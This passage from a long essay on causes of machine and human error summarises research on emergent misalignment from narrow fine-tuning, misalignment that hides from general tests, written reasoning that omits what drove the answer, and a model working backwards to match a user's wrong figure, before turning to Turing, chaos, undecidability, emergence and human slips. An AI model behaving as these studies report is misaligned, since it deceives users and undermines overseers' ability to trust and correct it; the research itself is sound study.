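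How often the effect appeared depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives Betley's rates as 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent across a set of 48 chosen in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise when Betley's team trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes.

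The researchers trained the same model with and without the insecure code, and only the version trained on that code went wrong in this way. This is strong evidence that the code was the cause. But the code contained no praise of dictators, so someone had to look inside the model to explain why training on it led to such praise.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first found that the effect extended beyond code. After fine-tuning on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. They then compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. They tested each by artificially strengthening it and found ten with especially strong effects.

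The strongest feature, named "toxic persona", responded to text associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Further training on about 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. The narrow training examples therefore seem to have strengthened something the model had already learned about how certain kinds of characters talk.

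Work in 2026 extended this explanation to models with public weights and found gaps in it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four such models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the answers to the eight standard questions were then misaligned, compared with less than half a per cent after training on good advice. Strengthening a single feature in one model, without harmful fine-tuning, raised the rate to 62 per cent.

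Random features from the same pool had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the chosen features matter. But only a fifth of the features the researchers had picked as promising produced misalignment. How much a feature had changed during fine-tuning also didn't predict how strongly it could control the behaviour, so comparing the models before and after fine-tuning cannot by itself identify the cause.

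Vetter and colleagues then tried to trace the effective features back to the original training data. The developers had not published that data, so the researchers searched a million web documents from another collection. The documents that activated the features most strongly included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The stories may have helped create the features, but this experiment does not establish that they did.

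Nadaf tested a different claim, that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning begins. In a Qwen model with about 14 billion weights, Nadaf found a small set of directions in its internal activity that distinguished a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions Nadaf had found to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

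Two other findings weaken what would otherwise be strong evidence that the structure was a cause. Blocking it also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, so the intervention was not very selective. In Nadaf's fine-tunes, insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the same code presented as educational. Betley found the opposite. Nadaf's results all come from one model, so they may not apply to larger ones.

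Researchers are also developing better ways to connect behaviour with particular training examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines internal directions of this kind with estimates of how much each example affected the weights. The most direct test would be to remove an example and train again, but repeating this for every example would take far too much computation. Even a perfect test might not find a single example responsible for the behaviour, because 6,000 examples could together have an effect that none of them had alone.

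Misalignment can also remain where ordinary tests don't find it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on models that misbehave only when a prompt resembles the context of their harmful training. Mixing in other data or training further on harmless examples hid the problem from general tests but did not remove it. This is a reason to be cautious about repairs such as OpenAI's, which used 200 harmless examples.

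### Systematic and incoherent errors

A model that gives bad answers 20 per cent of the time gives acceptable ones the rest of the time, sometimes to the same question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much varies from one attempt to the next. They divide the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from *bias*. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time is right on average, but its squared error is also 4, all of it from *variance*. A model that alternates between 10 and 14 has an average of 12, so its squared bias and its variance are both 4. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0, 1 and one half in these three cases.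 For multiple-choice questions, they use a related formula based on probabilities.

They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions and software repairs. On questions where the models reasoned for longer, more of the error came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also much more incoherent than shorter ones, although about as accurate, so the pattern doesn't seem to come only from hard questions producing erratic answers.

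Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest ones tended to be more incoherent, though this second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected from statistics, but an AI system can't do this with an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on long, complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence is limited to models from 2025 and mostly to tasks with clear right answers. They think the training objectives for these tasks were close to what people wanted, and they expect systematic error to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing. Emergent misalignment has both systematic and random elements, since fine-tuning consistently raises the rate of bad answers but chance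 helps determine which answers are bad.

The randomness in a language model's output is usually only apparent. Software picks tokens using numbers that a fixed calculation produces from a starting value, the *seed*. If engineers save the seed and control the batch size, they can replay a wrong answer. They may find that seed 41 gives a wrong answer and seed 42 a right one. Zeller defines the actual cause as the smallest difference between failure and success, which in this case is the choice of seed. But engineers wouldn't repair the model by forbidding seed 41. It would be more useful to know why the weights made the wrong answer so probable, which the seed doesn't explain.

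### Whether written reasoning gives the cause

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text reported what produced the answer, tracing an error would be easy. To test whether it does, researchers add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions the addition.

Miles Turpin and colleagues reported an early test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations justified that choice without mentioning the pattern.

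Newer models trained specifically to reason had the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

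Circuit tracing lets researchers compare a model's written steps with its mechanism more directly. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1.

In another case, a user asked for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and said he had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. The graph indicated that the model had worked backwards from the user's 4 to find a cosine that would produce it. A reader who checked the written steps would find the false cosine and might mistake it for a slip in calculation, though the user's suggestion had led to it.

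Written reasoning can still be informative. DeepSeek-R1 probably counted the D correctly because it spelled out the word, which made the text part of how it reached the answer. After Wang and colleagues rewarded a version of o3-mini for insecure code, its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", which fits the features they found in GPT-4o. But investigators can't tell from the text alone whether it reflects how a model reached its answer. They need to change the prompt or the model and see what happens. Psychologists run similar experiments on people, who also give mistaken reports of their own reasons.

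## Unpredictability and emergence in deterministic machines

Even when engineers can reproduce a language model's answer word for word, they could not have predicted it. People often infer from their surprise that nothing determined the outcome. Premise 3 relies on this inference whenever the only evidence that human behaviour is uncaused is that nobody predicted it.

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and could calculate the whole future. Turing thought this kind of prediction was more practical for computers, since anyone who has a machine's transition table, state and inputs can work out its later states. But prediction can fail even if the machine is fully deterministic. A predictor may not have the table or know the exact starting state, some questions about programs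 have no general method of solution, and sometimes the prediction itself changes the result.

### Turing's surprises

One version of Lovelace's objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated hurriedly and carelessly. He might assume that two voltages were the same, forget that this was an assumption, and be astonished by the result. He expected critics to say that such surprises came from a creative act in his own mind and were no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

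Turing thought that people who claim machines can never surprise us wrongly assume that someone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. He considered philosophers and mathematicians especially prone to this mistake. A person who knows how to multiply still has to work out 3,540,675,445 times 7,076,345,687.

Turing could have avoided these surprises by being more careful, but he also had a stronger example. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for an untried number. Trying all of the roughly 10 quadrillion sixteen-figure numbers, at two seconds each, would take about 600 million years.

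The replies were unpredictable only to people who lacked the program. Anyone who had it could work out the right reply by following the instructions, and the same number would presumably always get the same reply. Modern encryption depends on functions of this kind, whose past outputs don't help an eavesdropper predict the next one.

Turing used the program against an argument much like premise 3. Some people held that humans can't be machines because no complete set of laws governs what they do. Turing answered that we can find such laws only by observation, and that nobody could ever be entitled to say, "We have searched enough." His program followed a rule that a thousand years of watching might not reveal. By the same reasoning, a waiter who has served a customer for ten years without finding a rule that fits all the customer's orders has only very weak evidence that there isn't one.

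### Chaos

Knowing the rule isn't always enough. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by 1 minus itself, and multiply the result by 4:

x → 4x(1 − x)

Starting from 0.2, the first step gives 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64. The second gives 4 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.9216, and the next two give about 0.2890 and 0.8219. Mathematicians call this rule the logistic map, and nothing in it is random. Now suppose that someone measures the starting value as 0.2000001, which is wrong by one ten-millionth:

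| Step | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0.2000001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000000 | 0.2000001 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 | 0.6400000 | 0.6400002 | 0.0000002 |
| 3 | 0.2890138 | 0.2890147 | 0.0000009 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.1479 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 0.8200 | 0.7095 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.1264 | 0.9750 | 0.85 |

A single step can shrink a small error or make it up to four times larger, but on average the error doubles. After 23 doublings, an error of one ten-millionth grows to about 0.84, almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting value ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only three or four steps.

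The philosopher Karl Popper used this kind of error growth to argue against Laplace. According to a London Review of Books review of his book *The Open Universe*, he argued that nobody can say how accurately we must know the present to predict the future to a given accuracy. That claim is too strong for the logistic map, where predicting each further step requires about one more binary digit of the starting value. But no finite number of digits is enough to predict every future step.

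Turing wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He added that digital machines don't behave like this, because reasonably accurate knowledge of their state now gives reasonably accurate knowledge of it later. This is usually true of voltages, though metastability is an exception. A circuit treats both 4.9 volts and 5 volts as a 1, so the small difference disappears at the next step. But when a computer runs the logistic map, small differences in the numbers it stores can grow into large ones.

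For example, one program might repeatedly calculate 4x(1 − x), feeding each result back in as the next x, while another does the same with the algebraically equal 4x − 4x². Computers commonly keep about 16 digits, and the two programs round differently. After 50 or 60 steps their results are unrelated, though each program will repeat its own sequence whenever someone reruns it. The weather, if it is deterministic, would also repeat itself from the same starting state, but nobody can put every molecule of air back where it was.

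### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A predictor who has both the program and its exact starting state can run a copy. This will show what the program does in the first hour or year, but may not show what it will ever do. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, describe a program that searches for larger and larger pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and prints a digit for each pair. Whether it will go on printing forever depends on whether there are infinitely many such pairs, which no mathematician knows.

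The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program will ever stop when it runs on a given input. No program can answer correctly in every case. To prove this, suppose that one can:

1. Call this program Oracle. It takes any program and any input, and always says correctly whether that program would stop on that input.
2. Write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and asks Oracle whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
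3. If Oracle answers yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Oracle answers no, Contrary stops at once.
4. Now run Contrary on its own text. If Oracle says that Contrary will stop, it loops forever, and if Oracle says that it won't stop, it stops.

Oracle is wrong about Contrary either way, so there can be no such program.

Many textbooks credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" doesn't appear there, and that Turing designed the machines in it to run forever. He did prove that no method can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol, which is an equivalent problem. The logician Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Some programmers still doubted the result in 1965, when several people disagreed with a short proof by the computer scientist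 Christopher Strachey in *The Computer Journal*, according to a blog post by egdaylight.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs compute. Rice's theorem says that no general method can tell whether a program has a given property, if the property depends only on the program's results and some programs have it while others don't. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of whether a program adds 1 to every number it receives. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, an example from the introductory article *Rice's Theorem* that anyone can answer by counting.

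The proof shows how any checker of behaviour could be used to solve the halting problem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives it in general form. Suppose, for example, that a checker can read any program and say whether it computes factorials correctly. To find out whether a program p stops on an input w, someone writes a new program that takes a number, runs p on w, discards the result, and then returns the number's factorial. The new program computes every factorial correctly if p stops on w, and never returns anything if p doesn't. The checker's verdict would therefore show whether p stops on w, which no program can always determine.

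So even if the hardware never fails, no general method can decide from a program's text whether it will depart from its specification.

Rice's theorem, however, rules out only a single method that is right about every program. People can still prove that a particular program works, and some programming languages allow only programs that stop. The theorem also requires unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so if it runs without new input, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. Someone could wait to see which happens, but even the Manchester machine had so many possible states that the wait might be far longer than the age of the universe.

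These limits matter when people apply the theorem to artificial intelligence. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude that no method can decide whether an arbitrary model's outputs meet a standard people have set for them. They recommend architectures that guarantee from the start that the model meets the standard and always stops. Their conclusion doesn't rule out establishing facts about a particular model.

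Undecidability limits every rule-following predictor, however fast, but the programs are still deterministic. A programmer could write a version of Oracle that is sometimes wrong and build Contrary around it. If this version predicted that Contrary would stop, Contrary would loop, and it would loop again on every replay.

### Devices that defy their predictors

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a simple physical device similar to Contrary. It is a box with a green light and a red light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if the prediction is red, it flashes green. The box is deterministic and easy to build, but nobody who has to show it their prediction can be right, even if they know everything about the box.

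Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, put this in symbols. Let P be the prediction and A the box's action. The prediction is correct if P = A, but the box makes A = not-P. The predictor would therefore have to satisfy

P = not-P

which has no solution. More information or a faster computer would not help.

An observer outside the universe, whose forecast never reached the box, could predict what the box will do. Suppose the predictor always displays "red" when it can't find a consistent answer. The box will then flash green, and the outside observer can work this out in advance. Rummens and Cuypers point out that even the predictor can work this out. But it can't display the right answer, because if it displayed "green" the box would flash red.

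In a 1965 essay, the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that cases like this reveal an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. In his version, the person works out the prediction from the same information the predictor has, rather than being told it, and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that the information must imply either a false prediction or none at all. Rummens and Cuypers reply that he confused what the information implies with what a physical predictor can deduce from it. In a deterministic universe, complete information still implies what the person will do. The unpredictability also isn't unique to humans, since a programmer can easily make a computer do the opposite of any prediction it receives.

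Donald MacKay, a British brain scientist who wrote about the question from 1960 onward, hoped to reconcile free will with determinism. He argued that a person's choice is logically indeterminate until they make it, because a prediction counts as true only if it would hold whether or not the person heard it. Rummens and Cuypers find that test implausible, because hearing a prediction is one of the causes of what happens next.

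Ismael's explanation also depends on the prediction affecting what the box does. To calculate what the box will do, the predictor has to know what prediction the box will receive, but that prediction is what the predictor is trying to work out. Forecasters can usually ignore the effects of their predictions. Calculating Jupiter's orbit, for example, doesn't noticeably move Jupiter. But publishing an election forecast can change who votes.

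Ismael adds that no one inside the universe could have Laplace's complete information. However many past events a predictor lists, something not on the list could still interfere. According to relativity, no signal can travel faster than light. To be certain what will happen here in one minute, a predictor would have to know about everything within about 18 million kilometres, but light from the edge of that region won't arrive until the minute is over. A cosmic ray about to hit an aircraft's computer travels at almost the speed of light, so hardly any warning could reach the aircraft before the ray does.

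Other philosophers have suggested that the predictor fails because no real measurement is perfectly precise. Dorst answers in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that engineers could make the box tolerate small errors, for example by having it flash green whenever a lever is within a certain range. The box's behaviour would then be easy to calculate from imprecise measurements, but the predictor would still fail if it had to reveal the result.

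Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, objects that the paradox shows only that nobody can make a correct prediction while helping to falsify it, not that a deterministic universe is unpredictable. This restriction is fair, because the difficulty disappears if the predictor seals the prediction in an envelope until the light has flashed. The same prediction fed to the same box will also always produce the same light.

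A customer who orders coffee whenever a waiter tells him that he will order tea behaves like the box. Although he defies the prediction, the waiter's remark helped cause his order. Being predictable doesn't make people less free, either. In an example from Rummens and Cuypers, someone predicts that a man will help his neighbour fix a shed tomorrow. If the man sees no good reason not to help and does so, the correct prediction doesn't make him less free.

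### Weak emergence

People also say that some behaviour "emerges" from a system and that nobody put it there. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau precisely defined one form of emergence, which he called "innocent". A large-scale feature of a system is *weakly emergent* if it follows from the parts, their starting arrangement and the rules they obey, but can be derived only by simulating the system.

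The standard example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Its grid is made of square cells, each of which is live or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. The rules include nothing about movement, but one pattern of five live cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal. Another pattern of five live cells, the R-pentomino, grows and changes for 1,103 steps, sending out six gliders, before it settles into fixed and repeating patterns.

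It is hard to see how anyone could have learned the number 1,103 without running those steps. Life can also imitate any computer program, given a suitable starting pattern and a large enough grid. The halting problem therefore applies to Life, so there is no general method for determining whether a given starting pattern will eventually die out.

Chris Langton, a researcher in artificial life, described an even simpler system in 1986. An "ant" stands on a grid of white cells, facing one of four directions. It turns right if its cell is white and left if the cell is black, then switches the cell's colour and moves forward one cell. On an empty grid, its first four moves take it round a small square to its starting cell, which is now black, so it turns left. After a few hundred moves its trail becomes an irregular mess, which grows for about 10,000 moves. Then the ant begins to repeat a cycle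 of 104 moves that carries it away along a diagonal, leaving a striped band called a highway. Mathematicians have proved that the ant can't stay within a limited area forever. Nobody has proved that it always ends up building a highway, whatever finite pattern of black cells it starts with, though it has done so in every case tried so far.

Samuel could reply that the highway was in the rules all along, and in one sense it was, because it follows from them. But Langton could write the rules without knowing they would produce a highway, so "put in" can't mean here that somebody intended or even foresaw the result.

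Bedau's definition may be too strict in one way. Someone who has watched a lone glider for four steps can calculate, without simulating the rest, that it will be 250,000 cells further along the diagonal after a million steps. It may therefore be better to treat weak emergence as a matter of degree, depending on how much simulation a prediction needs.

The definition also seems to include too much. A program can produce a stream of digits with no pattern that would allow a shorter description than listing them, and simulation may be the only way to predict them, but it is odd to call them emergent. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain therefore also requires the large-scale behaviour to be compressible, meaning that a shorter description can capture it. The highway meets this requirement because a description of one 104-move cycle also covers all the later ones.

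*Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (Schmickl, 2022) goes further and argues for strong emergence in Life. Models of the whole grid could predict some of its large-scale properties after they were fitted to simulation data, but a model built up from the individual cells failed. That cell-based model was simplified, however. The simulations themselves consisted only of cells following Conway's rules, so the properties did follow from those rules.

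Weakly emergent behaviour can have a fully traceable history. The cell directly behind Langton's ant is the one it has just left, and its colour shows which way the ant turned there. If the cell is black now, it was white before, so the ant turned right. Someone could therefore trace a highway back, one move at a time, to the empty grid. This would reveal an exact cause for every move, but no instruction to build a highway.

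### Strong emergence and Kim's objection

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguished this from the far more radical idea of *strong emergence*. In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), he calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it can't be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the parts. He gives nearly the same definition in *Strong and weak emergence* (2006). Gliders aren't strongly emergent, because anyone can deduce them from the rules and the starting pattern with enough calculation. If something is strongly emergent from physics, the laws of physics aren't the only fundamental laws of nature.

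Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red. He also thinks we can coherently imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. Many philosophers reject both arguments. One objection to the first is that when the scientist sees red, she may gain only a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew.

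Even if Chalmers is right, consciousness still depends on the brain. He thinks it plausible that duplicating a person's brain state would, by natural law, duplicate the person's experience too. In his view, the laws connecting brain states with experiences are additional basic laws that nobody could derive from physics.

Chalmers distinguishes emergent qualities, such as the experience of red, from emergent behaviour. Behaviour would be strongly emergent if the ordinary laws governing particles didn't fully determine what particles do in certain complex arrangements, and further laws were needed. Philosophers call this *downward causation*, because the whole would affect the movements of its parts. Chalmers finds nothing incoherent in the idea but doesn't know whether it ever happens. He thinks the most likely case is measurement in quantum mechanics, on interpretations that give measurement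 its own law.

The best-known objection to downward causation comes from Jaegwon Kim's "Making Sense of Emergence" (1999), on which Kim (2006) draws heavily. Suppose that pain is an emergent property and that a woman's pain makes her pull her hand away. The pain depends on the state of her neurons. If every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, then something physical, presumably those neurons, was enough to move her hand. The pain then contributes nothing to the movement, unless the movement had two sufficient causes, as when two bullets, each enough to kill, hit a man at once. Kim thought it absurd that this should happen every time anyone feels pain. An emergentist must therefore either accept that emergent properties cause nothing or deny that physical causes are always enough.

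In the 1920s the British philosopher C. D. Broad, an emergentist, held that chemical compounds have properties that nobody could deduce from their elements, and that special laws connect the two levels. This view was reasonable at the time, but physicists soon used quantum mechanics to explain how atoms bond, and chemistry stopped being a good example of such properties. Nobody has found particles in a brain that break the laws they obey elsewhere, though nobody can track every particle in a living brain.

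A different reply is that the two causes don't compete. The philosopher Stephen Yablo gave the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's scarlet color was enough to produce the peck, but "it pecked because the triangle was red" is a more informative explanation, since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson one too. Similarly, the pain might be a cause of the woman's movement if she would have pulled her hand away with slightly different neurons firing, as long as she was in pain. The reply works best if the pain is a more general description of what the neurons do, as red is of scarlet. It is less convincing if the pain is strongly emergent, because it would then be something in addition to the neurons.

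Weak emergence avoids the objection. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* accepts a kind of downward causation in which the whole has no causal power apart from that of its parts. If a glider hits another pattern and destroys it, the glider is not an additional cause alongside its live cells.

Kim's argument would also apply to machines if it ruled out every cause above the level of physics. Each time a Therac-25 gave an overdose, some arrangement of voltages was enough to turn on the beam, so the programming error would not count as a cause. Yet engineers reasonably say that the error helped cause the overdoses. Anyone who makes the everyday argument has to agree, because premise 1 treats the program as a cause, and must therefore explain how a program can be a cause when the voltages are enough. A similar explanation might show how a person's reasons can be causes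 even if the activity of their neurons is enough to produce what they do.

### From "emergent" to "uncaused"

Weakly emergent behaviour has a cause, though people sometimes infer that emergent behaviour has none. In the Game of Life, every cell changes because of its own state and its neighbours', and the same start always leads to the same result. Emergent misalignment also has a cause, despite its name, since researchers have traced it to training.

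Strong emergence doesn't support the inference either, at least as Chalmers describes it. On his account, an experience of red comes from a brain state through a law that isn't part of physics. Strongly emergent behaviour would come from the arrangement of the whole system. Someone who knew only the laws of physics might fail to find a sufficient cause in the parts, because they had left out some of the laws.

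The inference requires something stranger than either kind, namely behaviour that no earlier state of the parts or the whole produced, even through a probabilistic law. Perhaps the closest view is the one Symons (2018) attributes to emergentists in *Brute Facts about Emergence*. He argues that they are committed to properties that are not entirely explainable by what came before, and so to *brute facts*, which have no explanation. This conflicts with the *principle of sufficient reason*, which says that everything has an explanation.

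But an event can involve a brute fact and still have a cause. Even if nothing explains why a certain brain state goes with pain rather than with the taste of lemon, that brain state may still cause the pain every time. Deterministic universes can contain brute facts too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Causal Determinism* observes that determinism doesn't require an explanation of why things were as they were at the beginning of time.

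Strong emergence could still make people different from machines. If special laws applied to the arrangement of a living brain but not to that of a computer, human behaviour would have a kind of cause that a computer's behaviour lacks. But human behaviour would still have a cause, so it would not be the behaviour that premise 3 describes.

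## The causes of human errors and human behaviour

Premise 3 is that some human behaviour has no cause of the kind that machine errors are supposed to have. Because the claim is only about some behaviour, nobody can refute it by finding causes for particular acts, however many. But the people who make the argument usually have in mind behaviour such as inexplicable slips, sudden changes of character and things done on a whim, and researchers have looked for causes of all of these.

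### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing agreed with his critics that nobody could write rules telling a person what to do in every situation. For example, drivers stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault may turn on both at once. Stopping is probably safest, but it could lead to another problem the rules don't cover. Turing suspected that people argue that anyone who lived by a complete set of rules would be a machine, that no such rules exist, and that humans therefore can't be machines. This is as invalid as arguing that all poodles are dogs, that Rex isn't a poodle, and that Rex therefore isn't a dog.

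Turing thought people might be confusing *rules of conduct* with *laws of behaviour*. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can know and act on, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to the human body, and Turing's example was "if you pinch him he will squeak". He accepted that every machine obeys laws of behaviour, so if no complete set of them governed humans, humans would not be machines. But nobody could establish by searching that no such set exists, as his Manchester program illustrates. Nor could a search prove that a set of laws is complete. Researchers can show only whether behaviour that seemed to have no cause turned out to have one on closer study.

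### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist Donald Norman classified everyday slips in "Categorization of Action Slips" (1981), and the psychologist James Reason developed a broader scheme in *Human Error* (1990). In a *slip*, a person does something other than what they intended. A *lapse* is a failure of memory, such as walking into a room and forgetting why. In a *mistake*, the person does what they intended, but the plan was wrong. A doctor who means to prescribe one drug but writes the name of another has made a slip. If she prescribes the drug she meant to, but for a disease the patient doesn't have, she has made a mistake.

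Mistakes are similar to Turing's errors of conclusion, since a reasonable plan may still be wrong. Slips are closer to his errors of functioning, and J. R. Lucas likened people's inconsistencies to a machine's occasional malfunctions. But healthy people make slips every day, so a slip doesn't require a damaged part.

Norman explained many slips by supposing that a practised action runs with little attention once something has triggered it. If two actions share some steps, the more familiar one can take over. One man counting pages at a copying machine counted "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King", because he had recently been playing cards. Another came home from a run and threw his sweaty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in a different room. The toilet and the basket are both open containers, and Norman thought the man's intention had been too vague to distinguish them.

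Slips follow patterns. Reason asked 35 volunteers to keep diaries for two weeks, and they recorded more than 400 slips, many of them in routine tasks that they could do without thinking. The diaries can't show how often slips really happen, because people don't notice all of them, but they do show that when people slip, they tend to do something they often do.

One of the errors behind the Therac-25 accident in Tyler was a slip of this kind. The operator typed "x" when she meant to type "e". Leveson and Turner write that most of her patients needed X-rays, so she was used to typing "x". Her habit explains why she typed that letter and not another, but it doesn't explain why she slipped with this patient, since she had presumably often typed "e" correctly despite the same habit. To explain that, we would need to know what was different that afternoon.

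### Brain activity before an error

Eichele, Debener and colleagues (2008) looked for such a difference in the brain in *Prediction of human errors by maladaptive changes in event-related brain networks*. According to HealthDay News' *Brain Patterns Predict Mistakes* (2008), 13 healthy people aged 22 to 29 each did a simple task about 400 times in a scanner. They saw a row of arrows and had to press the button on the side the middle arrow pointed to. In half the rounds the other arrows pointed the opposite way, which makes errors more likely. The participants got 8 to 9 per cent of the rounds wrong.

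The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which lag several seconds behind the activity of neurons, so the responses to successive rounds overlapped. The researchers separated them mathematically to estimate the activity of each set of brain regions in each round. About 30 seconds before an error, while the person was still giving correct answers, two changes began. The *default mode network*, a set of regions that are usually more active at rest, quietened down less than it normally does during a task. Activity also fell in frontal regions that help a person sustain effort.

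Eichele told HealthDay News that an error was 50 per cent more likely when this pattern occurred. If that means a rise from about 8 per cent to about 12, most answers that followed the pattern would still be correct. The pattern did not precede every error, and Eichele described it as a contributing factor that might reflect a tired brain. The researchers observed the pattern without manipulating it, so something else could have caused both it and the errors.

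*Mal-adaptation of event-related EEG responses preceding performance errors* (2010) reports a follow-up study of 70 students, using electrodes on the scalp. Easy rounds, with all the arrows pointing the same way, made up half the total but 63 per cent of the rounds leading up to an error. Over the last five rounds before an error, the students' responses sped up by about 2.5 milliseconds per round, and a brain signal associated with conflicting arrows grew weaker. Hard rounds, in which the arrows conflicted, accounted for 82 per cent of the errors. After an error, the students slowed down by about 42 milliseconds. The order in which the computer showed the arrows therefore contributed to some of the errors.

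Other findings complicate this account. *Default Network Activity Is Associated with Better Performance in a Vigilance Task* (Bogler, Vowinkel and colleagues, 2017) linked default network activity to better performance, so such activity is not a general sign of a coming error. *Errors can be related to pre-stimulus differences* (Britz and Michel, 2009) used the Stroop task, in which people see the name of one colour printed in another and name the ink colour. It also found that brain activity differed before errors, but Britz and Michel hypothesised that errors come from random fluctuations. The arrow researchers think that the brain adjusts to easy rounds and the adjustment backfires on the next hard one. Both explanations could be true, but of different errors.

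### A tumour and a change of character

In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old schoolteacher in Virginia who had begun collecting child pornography and had made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him and let him choose between a treatment programme and prison. The programme expelled him for propositioning people there. The night before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache, and a scan revealed an egg-sized tumour pressing on the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps people control impulses.

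After surgeons removed the tumour, the man's urges went away. He completed a treatment programme and returned home. Months later, his headaches returned and he secretly began collecting pornography again. A scan showed that the tumour had grown back. Surgeons removed it, and the urges disappeared again.

As in one of Zeller's experiments, the suspected cause was removed, restored and removed again, although here nobody planned it. The tumour is a much better explanation for the man's improved behaviour than fear of prison, because he had faced prison before the first operation too, and it hadn't stopped him.

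The tumour was still not a sufficient cause of the man's behaviour. Most people with tumours in the same part of the brain do not behave as he did, and he had been interested in pornography since his teens. He also said he had known his behaviour was wrong. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* is a review that includes Burns and Swerdlow's patient, and the lesions, or areas of damage, in its cases were in very different parts of the brain.

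### Lesions and crime

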